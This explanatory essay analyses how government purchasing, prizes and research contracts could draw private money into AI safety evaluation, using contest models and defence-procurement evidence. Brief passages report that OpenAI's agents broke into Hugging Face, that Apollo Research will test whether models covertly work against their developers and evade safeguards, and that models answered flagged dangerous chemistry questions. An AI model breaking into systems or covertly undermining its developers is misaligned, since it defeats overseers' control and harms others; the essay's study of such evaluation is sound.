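# Government purchasing and prizes as incentives for private investment in AI safety evaluation

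## Safety testing tools and the ways a government can pay for them

A safety evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that develop AI systems do much of this testing, and specialist firms, non-profit groups and a few government institutes do the rest. A government that wants more or better tests can pay for them directly. It can also offer a contract or prize to encourage companies to develop tests with their own money, as governments have sometimes done to obtain weapons, vaccines and secure computers. This approach is appealing because private investors cover part of the cost and bear much of the risk that the work fails.

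### What there is to buy

"AI testing" covers several products with quite different economics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, as the paper uses the term, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance, and may use both evaluation and verification. Assurance here means evidence, preferably independently checked, that a system meets a stated safety or security claim.

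The simplest thing for a government to buy is a single evaluation, which tests one system at one point in time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested developers' models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit those tests with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and was recently renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers keep changing the model and the software around it, so an accurate result can become misleading within days or weeks.

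Assurance tooling is the software, test sets, secure test environments and monitoring systems that produce evidence about an AI system's safety. These tools can be reused, so they outlast a single evaluation. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Experts assembled the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67%. The models mostly went on to answer even when they had recognised a question as possibly dangerous.

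Most of the expense of such a tool presumably comes from writing and checking the questions, since running one more model through them is cheap. But Scale's head of policy also told FedScoop that the questions have to stay secret, because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning that they do well on the test without having the ability or caution it was meant to measure. A test set therefore loses value once it leaks, so the seller cannot let every prospective customer inspect it.

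The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a commercial independent audit, the British Standards Institution (BSI)'s Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service. It checks whether an AI system performs as intended by examining its algorithms, models and datasets, and it measures bias according to an international standard. Audits of the most capable ("frontier") systems are less settled. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each will examine. Apollo Research, for instance, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff must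 involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. One outside researcher also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice. The two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the top level. A government could not buy such an audit today, and could only pay for the research and tools that might make one possible.

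### Who makes the tools

The large developers have the most money and the deepest access to their models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their models in-house during development as well as just before release, so that engineers can correct weaknesses during training.

Third-party assessors, which test or audit a developer's systems independently, are tiny by comparison. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and notes that such evaluators are mostly non-profits. The UK government counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with combined gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. But that market includes every kind of assurance,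 and firms that do independent checking are a relatively small part of it.

Government institutes are not large either. According to an Associated Press report, published in Spanish by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and has stopped publishing its research.

A contract for a few million dollars may determine whether a small specialist testing group can hire next year, but a large developer may not consider it worth the paperwork.

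### Why companies may spend too little

The standard economic argument goes back to Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 why private firms underinvest in research. As *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, using knowledge does not use it up, and its owner can only partly keep others from using it, so whoever paid for the discovery collects only a fraction of its value.

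Safety tests fit this description fairly well. If DualChem leads a developer to stop its model from helping a poisoner, most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk and who pay neither Scale nor the developer. *Market Shaping Resources*, an explainer from the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that studies how funders can steer private research, lists spillovers to competitors among the reasons firms hold back from investing. A developer that works out how to measure a new danger and publishes the method saves every competitor the work of doing the same. If it keeps the method secret, outsiders have little reason to believe the results.

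Buyers also struggle to tell a good test from a bad one. The UK government calls the quality of what is sold in its assurance market "currently unclear", and cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Customers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so a careful supplier with higher costs loses sales to a careless one that makes the same claims for less. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to developers, but it holds at least as strongly for the specialist firms, because their whole product is credibility.

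Specialists also have few buyers for what they make. This gives each buyer the bargaining power to wait until a supplier has spent money it can't recover, then push down the price or change the terms. Suppliers that expect this problem, known as hold-up, invest less from the start. Relying on a few developers for income also compromises suppliers' independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims for AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had earlier recorded warnings that auditors can become captive to whoever pays them.

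It is debatable how much of this applies to large developers, since they have selfish reasons to test. Brundage and colleagues mention catching faults before they become costly incidents and winning over hesitant business customers. The shortfall is therefore probably smallest for in-house tests that protect the developer's own product, and largest for shared tools and independent checks. Arrow's argument implies that there is a shortfall but gives no estimate of its size.

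### Five ways to pay

A government can pay for work before anyone knows the result (push funding) or pay for the result itself (pull funding). The table compares five methods, mostly using Clancy and colleagues' definitions. The least familiar, an advance market commitment, is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it or subsidise its purchase on stated terms.

| Method | When the government pays | Who bears the risk of failure | What the government must specify in advance |
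|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The government | The research question and the recipient |
| Research contract | During the work, often at milestones | Mostly the government; the contractor too if the price is fixed | The problem, timetable, budget and deliverables |
| Ordinary purchase | On delivery | The supplier, for whatever it spent before the sale | The product, the price and the supplier |
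| Prize | Once, after success | Every entrant; losers get nothing | The target, or the rule for ranking entries, and the sum |
| Advance market commitment | After success, as units sell | The product's developers, who may also bear the risk of weak demand | The technical requirements, the price or subsidy, and the quantity or total fund |

With the funding methods further down the table, the government risks less of its money on failure but has to know more exactly what it wants. Clancy and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with AI safety. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to describe what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. In such cases, they argue, payment for results is largely infeasible, and research contracts or actively managed research programmes fit better. A prize can still work if it goes to the best entry instead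 of the first to reach a fixed target, although someone must be able to rank the entries.

A testing tool is narrower than a safe system, and a government can specify parts of it, such as how many questions it has, whether they have been published before, and how closely its scores must agree with those of expert graders. It is much harder to write a contract requiring that a high score mean less danger in the world. Vague terms on this point put the supplier at risk, because a government that has promised to reward a "good" test can later declare the test not good enough and keep the money, and a court would have little basis for deciding the dispute.

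Public money for AI testing has so far often taken the form of push funding. The UK government set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, after an earlier grant challenge that gave four teams a little over £500,000 for ways to audit AI systems for bias. The government's procurement register, Find a Tender, also lists research contracts. AISI used one, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, to seek outside help with its evaluations, at a value of £5 million before tax. Another is a four-year, £10.5 million award for a Centre for AI Measurement, whose performance targets include at least three research outputs a year. That target is easy to verify but doesn't measure quality, which is roughly what one would expect when a buyer can identify a problem but can't specify the solution.

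The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, also issued a tender, worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post urging safety groups to bid, put the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8 million. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, won that lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. It names six organisations, counting subcontractors, so an even split of the €1.8 million would give each about €100,000 a year.

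The categories can overlap, as they do for SecureBio, a member of that consortium. SecureBio (2026) will do research by building custom biological tests and the infrastructure to run them, but it will also deliver tests it had already made, such as its Virology Capabilities Test. For those existing tests, the Commission is close to an ordinary customer buying a finished product. Somebody paid to develop them when this sale was at best a hope. Similarly, a research contract is formally push funding, but it also exerts some pull if the contractor expects a larger purchase to follow.

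Pull funding requires entrants to finance their work until the money arrives, and private firms usually pay more for capital than governments do. Clancy and colleagues warn that this can shut out capable groups that are short of cash, and that a prize can therefore lower the chance of success even though each remaining entrant tries harder. In AI testing, the independent groups are likely to be the ones short of cash. In the economic model of *Push or pull?*, a grant can be a better choice than pull funding when the funder is unsure both how able the researchers are and how hard they will work. Funders often compromise by paying at milestones.

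### Requiring a test and buying one

A government can also draw money into testing without buying tests itself, by requiring suppliers to show test results before it buys their AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with audit requirements in public procurement and the strictest ones for health and defence.

When testing is a condition of sale, the developer pays for it because it wants the larger contract for the AI system. It either tests in-house or hires an assessor, and being the assessor's customer raises doubts about the assessor's independence. When the government buys a testing tool, the seller is usually a specialist, and any private money comes from its investors, donors or reserves in anticipation of the sale.

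Making safety testing a condition of sale can lead developers to spend far more on testing than the government does, since they would otherwise lose the whole AI contract. This works only if the contract is worth more to the developer than the trouble of complying, and it encourages developers to use the cheapest test that will pass. If the rule requires "results" without specifying which ones, a developer can comply with tests it ran long ago. Buying a testing tool gives the government more control over quality, but limits the incentive to the size of the purchase.

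### Own money, and additional money

For either route, the question is whether the prospect of government money leads a company to spend additional capital of its own. Own capital is money a company spends at its own risk, without government reimbursement, either directly or through overhead charges. Additionality is the part of the spending that would not have happened without the incentive.

Suppose a testing firm spends £5 million on a new tool while it competes for a contract, and recovers £2 million of that from the government through a research award. Its own capital is £3 million. If it would have spent £2 million of its own money on the tool in any case, the additional part is £1 million. In general:

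additional own spending = (total spending − government reimbursement) − own spending without the incentive

A positive result is called crowding in, and means that public money has led the company to spend more of its own. A negative result is called crowding out, and means that the company has let the government pay for work it would otherwise have financed itself. A minister who announced that £2 million of public money had "unlocked" £3 million of private money would overstate the effect threefold if the company would have spent £2 million of that anyway.

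The last term in the formula is the difficult one because nobody observes it. Clancy and colleagues note that a prize adds little where existing grants already support enough work towards the same goal, and that a generous tax credit may pay firms to move research they would have done anyway. AI testing has a similar problem. OpenAI agreed to give the four outside groups access after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company linked the arrangement to a voluntary accord with the White House. Political pressure had produced the assessments without a purchase. If a government now made independent assessment a condition of its next contract with OpenAI, some of the assessments it received would be ones the company had already promised.

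## How a company decides whether to spend its own money

A company that develops a testing tool before it has a buyer risks losing the money it spends. It can estimate how much is worth risking, and that amount is usually much smaller than the value of the contract it hopes to win.

### The investment condition

The advertised value of a contract is a poor guide to what it is worth to a bidder, because most of the money goes on delivering the work. Development spending has to come out of the profit that remains. The company must also allow for the chance that a competitor wins, and for the chance that the government changes its mind before the tool is ready. It may, however, be able to sell the same tool to other customers. Putting these together, it makes sense for the company to spend its own money if

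p × q × V + O > C

Here V is the profit from the award, after the costs of delivery but before the cost of developing the tool. p is the chance of winning, and q is the chance that the government still buys. O is the profit the company expects from other customers whether or not it wins, and C is the amount of its own money the company would spend on development. V and O arrive later than C, so the company must discount them. If its investors require a return of 15% a year, a dollar of profit three years away is worth about 66 cents today.

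Suppose a testing firm bids for a $20 million contract with a 15% profit margin, so V is $3 million (ignoring the discount). If the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning and the purchase has an 80% chance of going ahead, the contract's expected value to the firm is $0.8 million. If other customers would bring in another $0.3 million, the firm can justify spending up to $1.1 million, less than 6% of the contract's advertised value.

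In the same example, the prospect of the government contract leads to additional spending only if the tool costs between $0.3 million and $1.1 million. At $0.2 million, the firm would build the tool for its other customers anyway, and at $1.5 million it won't build it even with the prospect of the contract.

Specialist testing firms and large developers can get quite different results from this calculation. A specialist's O is often small because it has few other buyers. A developer's O is higher because it can use a new test on its own models, but its C is also higher because it includes what its engineers would have earned the company on other work. A developer may therefore build some tests without a contract and turn down contracts to build others.

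### A contest between equal rivals

So far the chance of winning has been fixed, but a company can raise its chance by spending more, and so can its rivals. Wu (2023) describes a contest as a competition in which entrants bear costs they can't recover and only the frontrunners receive anything. The standard model of such a contest is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on the contest, so a company that accounts for a third of the spending has a one-in-three chance.

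Let x be what one firm spends on the tool, R what all its rivals spend together, and F a fixed cost of entering, such as writing the bid and obtaining security clearances. V is again the profit from the award. If the purchase is certain and there are no other customers, the firm's expected profit is

V × x/(x + R) − x − F

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating the expression with respect to x and setting the result to zero gives

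V × R/(x + R)² = 1

If there are n identical firms, each spends the same amount, so R is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

Each firm wins one time in n. Its expected profit is therefore V/n − (n − 1)V/n² − F, which simplifies to V/n² − F. Firms will enter as long as this is not negative.

As an illustration, let V be $40 million and F $2 million. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

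| Firms that enter | Each firm's spending on the tool | Total private spending, with entry costs | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 32.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 38.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 42.0 | −0.4 |

Four firms enter, and each spends $7.5 million on the tool and $2 million on entry, for a total of $38 million in private spending. A fifth firm would stay out, because each of the five would then expect to lose $0.4 million. A firm without rivals spends only the entry cost, since it wins however little it does. In practice the buyer would set a minimum standard, and the firm would spend just enough to meet it.

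Adding a rival lowers what each firm spends but raises the total. If the firms at least break even on average, their total spending cannot exceed V, the profit from the contract. At an illustrative margin of 10%, a profit of $40 million requires a $400 million contract, so the government would draw in less than ten cents of private money for each dollar of the contract. Government contracts for AI testing are far smaller. At the same margin, a contract the size of the UK AI Security Institute's £5 million research contract would yield £500,000 in profit, and two rivals would each spend £125,000 on the tool. If entering cost each firm more than £125,000, at least one would stay out.

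Sales to other customers can increase the most a firm is willing to spend. If every dollar spent on the tool brought back 20 cents from other sales, the firm's net cost would be 80 cents per dollar, and each of the four firms in the example would spend about $9.4 million instead of $7.5 million. If the government instead refunded half of each firm's spending on the tool, each would do $15 million of work but still pay only $7.5 million of it. The government would get more research for its money without attracting any more of the firms' own capital.

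The average also doesn't reflect the risk. One of the four firms gains $30.5 million, and each of the other three loses $9.5 million. An expected profit of $0.5 million is poor compensation for a three-in-four chance of losing $9.5 million. A large developer could absorb that loss, but a small non-profit assessor probably couldn't.

### What the model leaves out

Competitors are rarely equal. Suppose only two firms enter the $40 million contest, and one has to spend twice as much as the other to do work of the same quality, perhaps because it lacks access to the most capable models. By the same algebra, the two firms together would spend $17.8 million on the tool, compared with $20 million if they were equal. If the weaker firm had to spend four times as much, its expected profit before the entry cost would be $1.6 million, less than the $2 million it costs to enter, so it would stay out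 and the stronger firm would no longer have a reason to try hard.

Weak competition is common in government purchasing. Kang and Miller (2021) report that 44% of the US federal procurement budget in fiscal year 2015 went to contracts that drew a single bid. A lone bidder may still have spent heavily if it expected rivals to bid, but a government can't count on that, especially if it buys from the same firm repeatedly.

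The model also adds up what firms spend without measuring what the money produces. In the example, four firms spend $38 million and the government buys one tool. If all four wrote much the same set of chemistry questions, three-quarters of the work was duplication. But some duplication is useful in AI testing. A second secret set of questions can replace one that leaks, and two tests built by different methods can expose each other's mistakes. The government gets these benefits only if it buys or licenses the losing entries, or if the losers find other customers.

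Some spending also helps a firm win without improving the tool. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017) point out that many contests are partly productive and partly redistributive, although economists have tended to class them as one or the other. A contest for AI tests would be a mix of the two. Almost all of the $8 million of entry costs in the example might go on proposals, and part of the other $30 million might go on demonstrations and lobbying.

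Evidence from the US Air Force suggests that firms can become good at winning awards without becoming more useful to the buyer. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compares conventional research competitions, which tightly specified the technology, with "open" ones, in which firms proposed their own ideas. Winning an open competition led to more defence contracts outside the research programme and more commercial innovation. Winning a conventional one had neither effect, but it made the firm more likely to win further research awards.

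This problem is awkward in AI testing because the government needs a way to judge the tests themselves. An agency might rank tools by how closely their scores agree with those of expert graders on a sample of model answers. A firm could then tune its tool to the sample, or to the graders' habits, and win with a tool that fails on anything new. If the agency instead rewarded tools for the number of dangerous answers they uncovered, firms could add questions that are known to draw such answers but matter little. In the formula, money spent in these ways raises the chance of winning just as much as money spent on a better test. Private spending is therefore an unreliable measure of what the public gets from a contest, even when all of it is additional.

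### Evidence from US Navy contests

The best-documented case of a government running such contests is probably the US Department of Defense's Small Business Innovation Research program. In *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, Bhattacharya (2021) used data from the program's Navy contests to estimate how rivals and rewards affect research effort. The Navy invites a few small firms to work on a specified product. In Phase I, each firm gets about $80,000 to examine whether its ideas are feasible. Roughly 40% go on to Phase II, where they build and test prototypes. At most one then gets a Phase III contract to deliver the product.

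Delivery contracts are large but rare. Bhattacharya (2020), in *Understanding the Incentives for Small Businesses to Participate in the Acquisition Process*, counted 2,875 Navy contests between 2000 and 2012, and fewer than one in ten ended in a delivery contract. Phase II contracts averaged about $803,000, and delivery contracts averaged $8.77 million. About 10.5% of the contests that reached Phase II led to delivery, so a firm alone in Phase II could expect about $0.9 million in revenue from the delivery contract. Its expected profit would have been lower, which helps explain why the Navy pays for the prototypes.

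Nobody records what a product is worth to the Navy or what it costs the firm to deliver, so Bhattacharya inferred both from the contracts. A $10 million delivery contract implies that the firm could deliver for less than $10 million and that the Navy valued the product at more. He also assumed that firms do more research on more valuable projects, and that they stop when another dollar of research would return only a dollar. The Navy and the winning firm split the surplus, which is the product's value minus its delivery cost. Firms get about half of it, according to his summary in Microeconomic Insights.

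Rivals made less difference to effort than the Tullock model would suggest. Bhattacharya's *Supplement to "An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests"* (2021) simulates a contest with four firms in both research phases and compares its social surplus, the product's value minus the costs of delivery and research, with that of a one-firm contest. The extra attempts in Phase II added 309% to the one-firm surplus, and the firms' lower effort in that phase subtracted only 13%. Phase I subtracted another 31%, mostly because of the extra firms' research costs, which left a net gain of about 265%. Most prototypes fail, so a rival seldom takes a sale that the firm would otherwise have made. In Tullock's model somebody always wins, so every rival lowers a firm's chance of winning. A contest for a difficult new kind of AI test would probably be more like the Navy's, while one for a routine set of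 questions would be closer to Tullock's model.

Rivals can also reduce the prize, which Tullock's formula treats as fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Bhattacharya (2018) found that delivery contracts were about 35% smaller with an additional Phase II competitor, presumably because the Navy could threaten to buy from someone else. That figure is a correlation across only 151 contracts, and he calls the estimates somewhat imprecise.

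Giving the winner a larger share of the surplus encourages more research, up to a point. In the published estimates, raising the firms' share from about half to 61% increases total surplus by about 11%, and inviting more firms into the later phases increases it by 25%. Giving the winner the whole surplus would be a mistake in most contests. It raises social surplus by 39% with one firm but lowers it by 85% with four, because the firms spend too much trying to win the contract from one another and the Navy refunds part of the cost.

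The Department of Defense's own gains, after paying for the research, would instead be highest if firms got only 34% of the surplus and faced about half as much competition. An agency that buys AI tests on a tight budget would be similarly tempted to offer too little, even if a contest that paid firms more would be worth more to the public.

These results depend on Bhattacharya's model because the Navy never varied its contests at random. The model treats the firms in a contest as identical at the start and covers only what happens after the Navy has chosen them. Phase I contracts drew a median of seven offers, but about three-quarters of the contests had two or three entrants, so the model leaves out the cost of several failed proposals per contest. The program also admits only companies with fewer than 500 employees, so the findings are a better guide to specialist testing firms than to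 the large AI developers.

The larger problem is that the research effort in these estimates is mostly government money. Bhattacharya had no data on how much of their own money firms added to each contract, and measured effort by the size of the Navy's research awards. He cites a survey in which 34% of respondents said they had put internal funds into research stemming from Phase II, with an additional investment of about $300,000, and he suspects that even this is too high. Almost two-thirds of respondents reported little or no revenue from their projects, so other customers gave them little reason to add more. His 2020 report also cites Wallsten (2000), a study of the same program that found public awards displaced private research spending almost one for one.

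## Defence research contracts and the company money they attract

The Navy's contests involve small firms and mostly government money, but large defence contractors also choose to spend heavily before they have won anything. Lichtenberg (1986), in *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, argued that the government wants contractors to pay for some research themselves, even though it could hire them to do it, because it often doesn't know which firm is the most capable. In his account, the government can learn this from a proposal only if the bidder bears part of the proposal's cost.

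### A proposal as proof of ability

The US government mainly chose research contractors through "design and technical competitions". An agency issued a request for proposals, typically 1,100 to 2,500 pages long, and three or four firms usually responded with 23,000 to 38,000 pages each. Committees scored the proposals on many points, and the highest total generally won. Firms had to do real engineering work to score well. A Lockheed vice-president told the New York Times that the company had spent "in the low hundreds of millions of dollars" on research for a new fighter aircraft before submitting its proposal.

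Lichtenberg likened the score to a university degree. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can't see how able applicants are, so they treat education as a signal of ability. Spence set three conditions for such a signal to work, and Lichtenberg applied them to contractors:

1. The firm must be able to change the signal. A contractor can raise its score by putting more engineers on the proposal.
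2. A stronger signal must cost the firm money. If the government paid for every proposal, weak firms could submit excellent ones too.
3. The same signal must cost an able firm less than a weak one. Otherwise a high score may only show that the firm had more to spend.

The second condition allows a partial subsidy, which Lichtenberg thought might be justified if firms would otherwise spend too little. But if the weakest firms received the largest subsidies, the scores would be misleading.

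Lichtenberg found the third condition plausible but did not test it. He also cited Roberts, who argued in 1964 that technical scores mostly reflected what the evaluators already thought of the firms. If Roberts was right, the competitions would still attract company money as long as firms didn't know the result in advance, but the government would learn little from that spending.

### What a dollar of contracts attracted

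Lichtenberg estimated how much firms spent in this way by matching federal contract records with the accounts of 187 companies for 1979 to 1984. He related each company's own research spending to its sales to the government and its other sales. His model included fixed effects, meaning it compared each company with itself in other years, so that firms that always did a lot of research did not distort the result.

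Research also helps a company win contracts, so the two can rise together even if contracts have no effect on research. To address this, Lichtenberg calculated each company's "potential contracts", the government's total annual spending on all the types of product the company sold to it during the period. When the government buys more jet engines, this figure rises for every engine maker, including those that have done no extra research. He used it as an instrument, so his estimate relied only on the changes in a company's government sales that its potential contracts could predict. The estimate could still be biased, because a breakthrough in engine design could increase both government purchases and every engine maker's research.

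On these estimates, an extra dollar of sales to the government led to about 10 cents of extra company research, compared with 2.3 cents for a dollar of other sales. The figure was 42 cents for contracts awarded competitively and about 5 cents for other contracts, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Lichtenberg's 1988 article used data on 169 companies and estimated 54 cents for competitive contracts, according to Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*.

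Firms were competing for follow-on contracts as well as the initial work, which helps explain why 54 cents is so much higher than the contest model's figure of less than 10 cents per dollar for a contract with a 10% profit margin. In fiscal year 1984 the Department of Defense awarded $11.6 billion through design and technical competitions, and another $31.6 billion in follow-on contracts to firms that had won earlier competitions. For every dollar of work in the competition, a winner could hope for nearly three more without having to compete again. The 10-cent figure covers all government sales, so it is a better guide to what a whole purchase attracts.

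Research contracts awarded without competition seem to have reduced companies' own research spending. In the model without instrumental variables, a dollar of these contracts reduced it by 20 cents, while a dollar of competitive research contracts increased it by 48 cents. The estimates with instrumental variables had the same signs but were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

Lichtenberg also used the 10-cent figure to estimate how much of American industry's research was related to government purchases. In his sample, government sales accounted for $8.4 billion of the $29.3 billion of research that the model attributed to sales in 1984, or about 29%. He rounded this to 30% of private industrial research, up from about 20% in 1979.

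Lichtenberg also reports two lower estimates. Contractors reported that research with potential military relevance made up about 9% of company-funded research in 1983. Frederic Scherer classified about 15,000 patents by the industry most likely to use them and put the federal government's share at 15%. Lichtenberg concluded that the contractors' reports left out much of their military research. Companies may also have spent some of their growing government revenue on civilian research, which his model would count as procurement-related.

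### How much the government paid back

Part of this money came from the government. Independent research and development is research that a contractor chooses for itself, outside any specific contract. In the 1980s, the Department of Defense and NASA, the US space agency, let contractors charge part of its cost as overhead on cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays a supplier's approved costs. The research had to have potential military relevance, and major contractors negotiated a ceiling on these charges in advance.

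Suppose a company spends $10 million on independent research and spreads the cost evenly over its business. If cost-reimbursement contracts make up 60% of that business, it can bill the government for up to $6 million, or less if its ceiling is lower. The remaining $4 million or more comes from its own capital.

In 1983 major contractors reported $3.9 billion of independent research, and the government reimbursed $1.6 billion of it. The contractors paid the remaining $2.3 billion, or 59%, themselves. How much of that they would have spent anyway is unknown.

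Lichtenberg thought that the company accounts he used already excluded reimbursed research spending. If so, his estimates measure the companies' own spending, but they are much larger than what contractors reported. Applied to all Defense Department contracts in 1983, his model implies $11.9 billion of company research, about five times the $2.3 billion that contractors reported spending without reimbursement.

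Companies can still recover the cost of independent research as overhead if it is "allowable, allocable, and reasonable", according to Cioaca (2025) in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*. They bear the risk when they spend the money, because they recover it only if they have later contracts to charge it to. The spending is therefore hard to classify as private or government money, since the government may eventually pay for part of it.

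### Production profits as prizes

Reimbursement covers only part of a firm's research costs. William Rogerson's *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989) argues that firms pay the rest because they hope to profit from production. A government can't easily write a contract that pays for a good idea, because the two sides may never agree on how good the idea was. It can let the firm with the best design earn a profit when it makes the product, and that profit serves as a prize for the earlier research. A government that eliminates production profits therefore saves money on the current product but gives firms less reason to invest in the next one.

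Rogerson studied the underlying problem in a 1984 paper that Lichtenberg discusses. A contractor has no reason to make an effort if it receives the same fee whatever happens, but paying it more for reporting success gives it a reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration is a particularly serious problem when a favourable report leads to a large follow-on contract.

Share prices give some idea of how much a research contract is worth to the company that wins it. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, measured how investors reacted when listed companies won research contracts. In the version in Cioaca's dissertation, which covers 239 companies, a contract increased a company's market value by an average of 19 times the revenue the contract could bring. The median was 5.9 times for larger companies and 0.8 times for smaller ones. The gains were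 related to later production contracts, but only those awarded without competition to large companies or to vertically integrated ones, which can both do the research and make the product.

The average of 19 should be read with caution. About half of the awards coincided with a fall in the company's share price relative to the market, so the researchers had to separate the contract's value from the effect of other news by assuming a statistical distribution for each. Other distributions gave similar results, but a few very large gains account for part of the average.

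### Guaranteed demand

Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, studied how guaranteed demand affects company research. They use the term for the implicit promise that the winner of a research competition will get the follow-on purchase without having to compete for it.

Belenzon and Cioaca use NASA's lunar lander as an example. In April 2020 NASA awarded about $1 billion in research contracts to SpaceX, Blue Origin and Dynetics. It had planned to choose two of them for the next stage, but its budget was tight, and in April 2021 it gave a single $2.9 billion contract to SpaceX. Blue Origin protested and lost. That July it offered to cover up to $2 billion of the cost itself in return for a place in the programme. Belenzon and Cioaca attribute the offer to the billions of dollars in later purchases that a company could expect if its lander succeeded.

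NASA did not respond to Blue Origin's $2 billion offer. It opened another competition, from which it excluded SpaceX, and in 2023 awarded Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion. The offer shows how much a company may be willing to risk for a follow-on purchase, at least when its founder is as rich as Jeff Bezos. It is weaker evidence of what companies actually spend, because NASA never accepted it.

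#### Data and method

The statistical evidence covers 4,520 listed American companies between 1980 and 2015, all of which had research spending and at least one patent. Belenzon and Cioaca matched them to $4.2 trillion of federal contracts. The companies that sold to the government received an average of $17 million a year in research contracts and $84 million in production contracts.

As in Lichtenberg's study, contracts and research could rise or fall together for some other reason, such as a new technology or a slump in the industry. Belenzon and Cioaca used several instruments to deal with this. One predicts a company's research contracts from those that went to other firms in its industry. Another uses the difference between the budget each agency requested and the one Congress approved, which can result from political bargaining that has little to do with technology.

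#### Money, papers and patents

In the revised working paper, an extra $10 million of research contracts led companies to spend an extra $4.7 million on research. In the later version in Cioaca's dissertation, which uses the same $4.2 trillion of contracts as the published article, the estimate is $5.3 million. The standard error of this later estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.3 million to $9.4 million.

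The result also depends heavily on the instruments, because the same calculation without them gives only about $0.4 million. The paper's suggested explanation is that agencies direct contracts to companies in difficulty, partly to keep military suppliers in business, which would hide the effect in a simple comparison. But because the estimate is more than ten times larger with the instruments, it is only as reliable as they are. Some of the $5.3 million may also have come back to the companies as overhead, so it is an upper estimate of their own capital.

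The extra $10 million also led to 3% more scientific papers by company researchers and a 12% increase in the number of renowned scientists, identified from a biographical directory, whom companies employed. The authors found no increase in patents. They take papers as a measure of early-stage research and patents as a measure of later development, and conclude that companies invest alongside the government only in early-stage research. A government can more easily monitor development work and pay for it directly.

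Cioaca acknowledges other possible reasons for the lack of patents. A company with a secure government customer has less need to keep rivals out, and it may prefer to keep its methods secret. The papers are also weaker evidence of private investment than they appear, because a count of papers doesn't distinguish research the company paid for from research the contract paid for.

#### The end of the Cold War

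The paper's second test uses the end of the Cold War. Between 1988 and 1992 the Defense Department's contract spending fell by 38%, while some civilian agencies bought much more. The test focuses on industries in which research contracts jumped between 1991 and 1994 but total sales changed only moderately. It compares 111 companies that had held research contracts in the early 1980s with 1,284 that had not.

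The 111 companies produced more papers and employed more renowned scientists after the jump, but they did not produce more patents. Their own research spending did not rise either, so the additional own spending, as defined here, was zero. Cioaca suggests that they may have moved money from development to scientific research. If so, the contracts redirected existing company spending.

The claim that research contracts attract company money therefore rests mainly on instrumental-variable estimates. The Cold War comparison supports the narrower claim that contracts lead companies to do more science.

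### A promise nobody wrote down

Neither test measures guaranteed demand directly, because research contracts don't mention the later purchase and federal records don't link a production contract to the research contract that led to it. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore infer the guarantee from where its effects appear.

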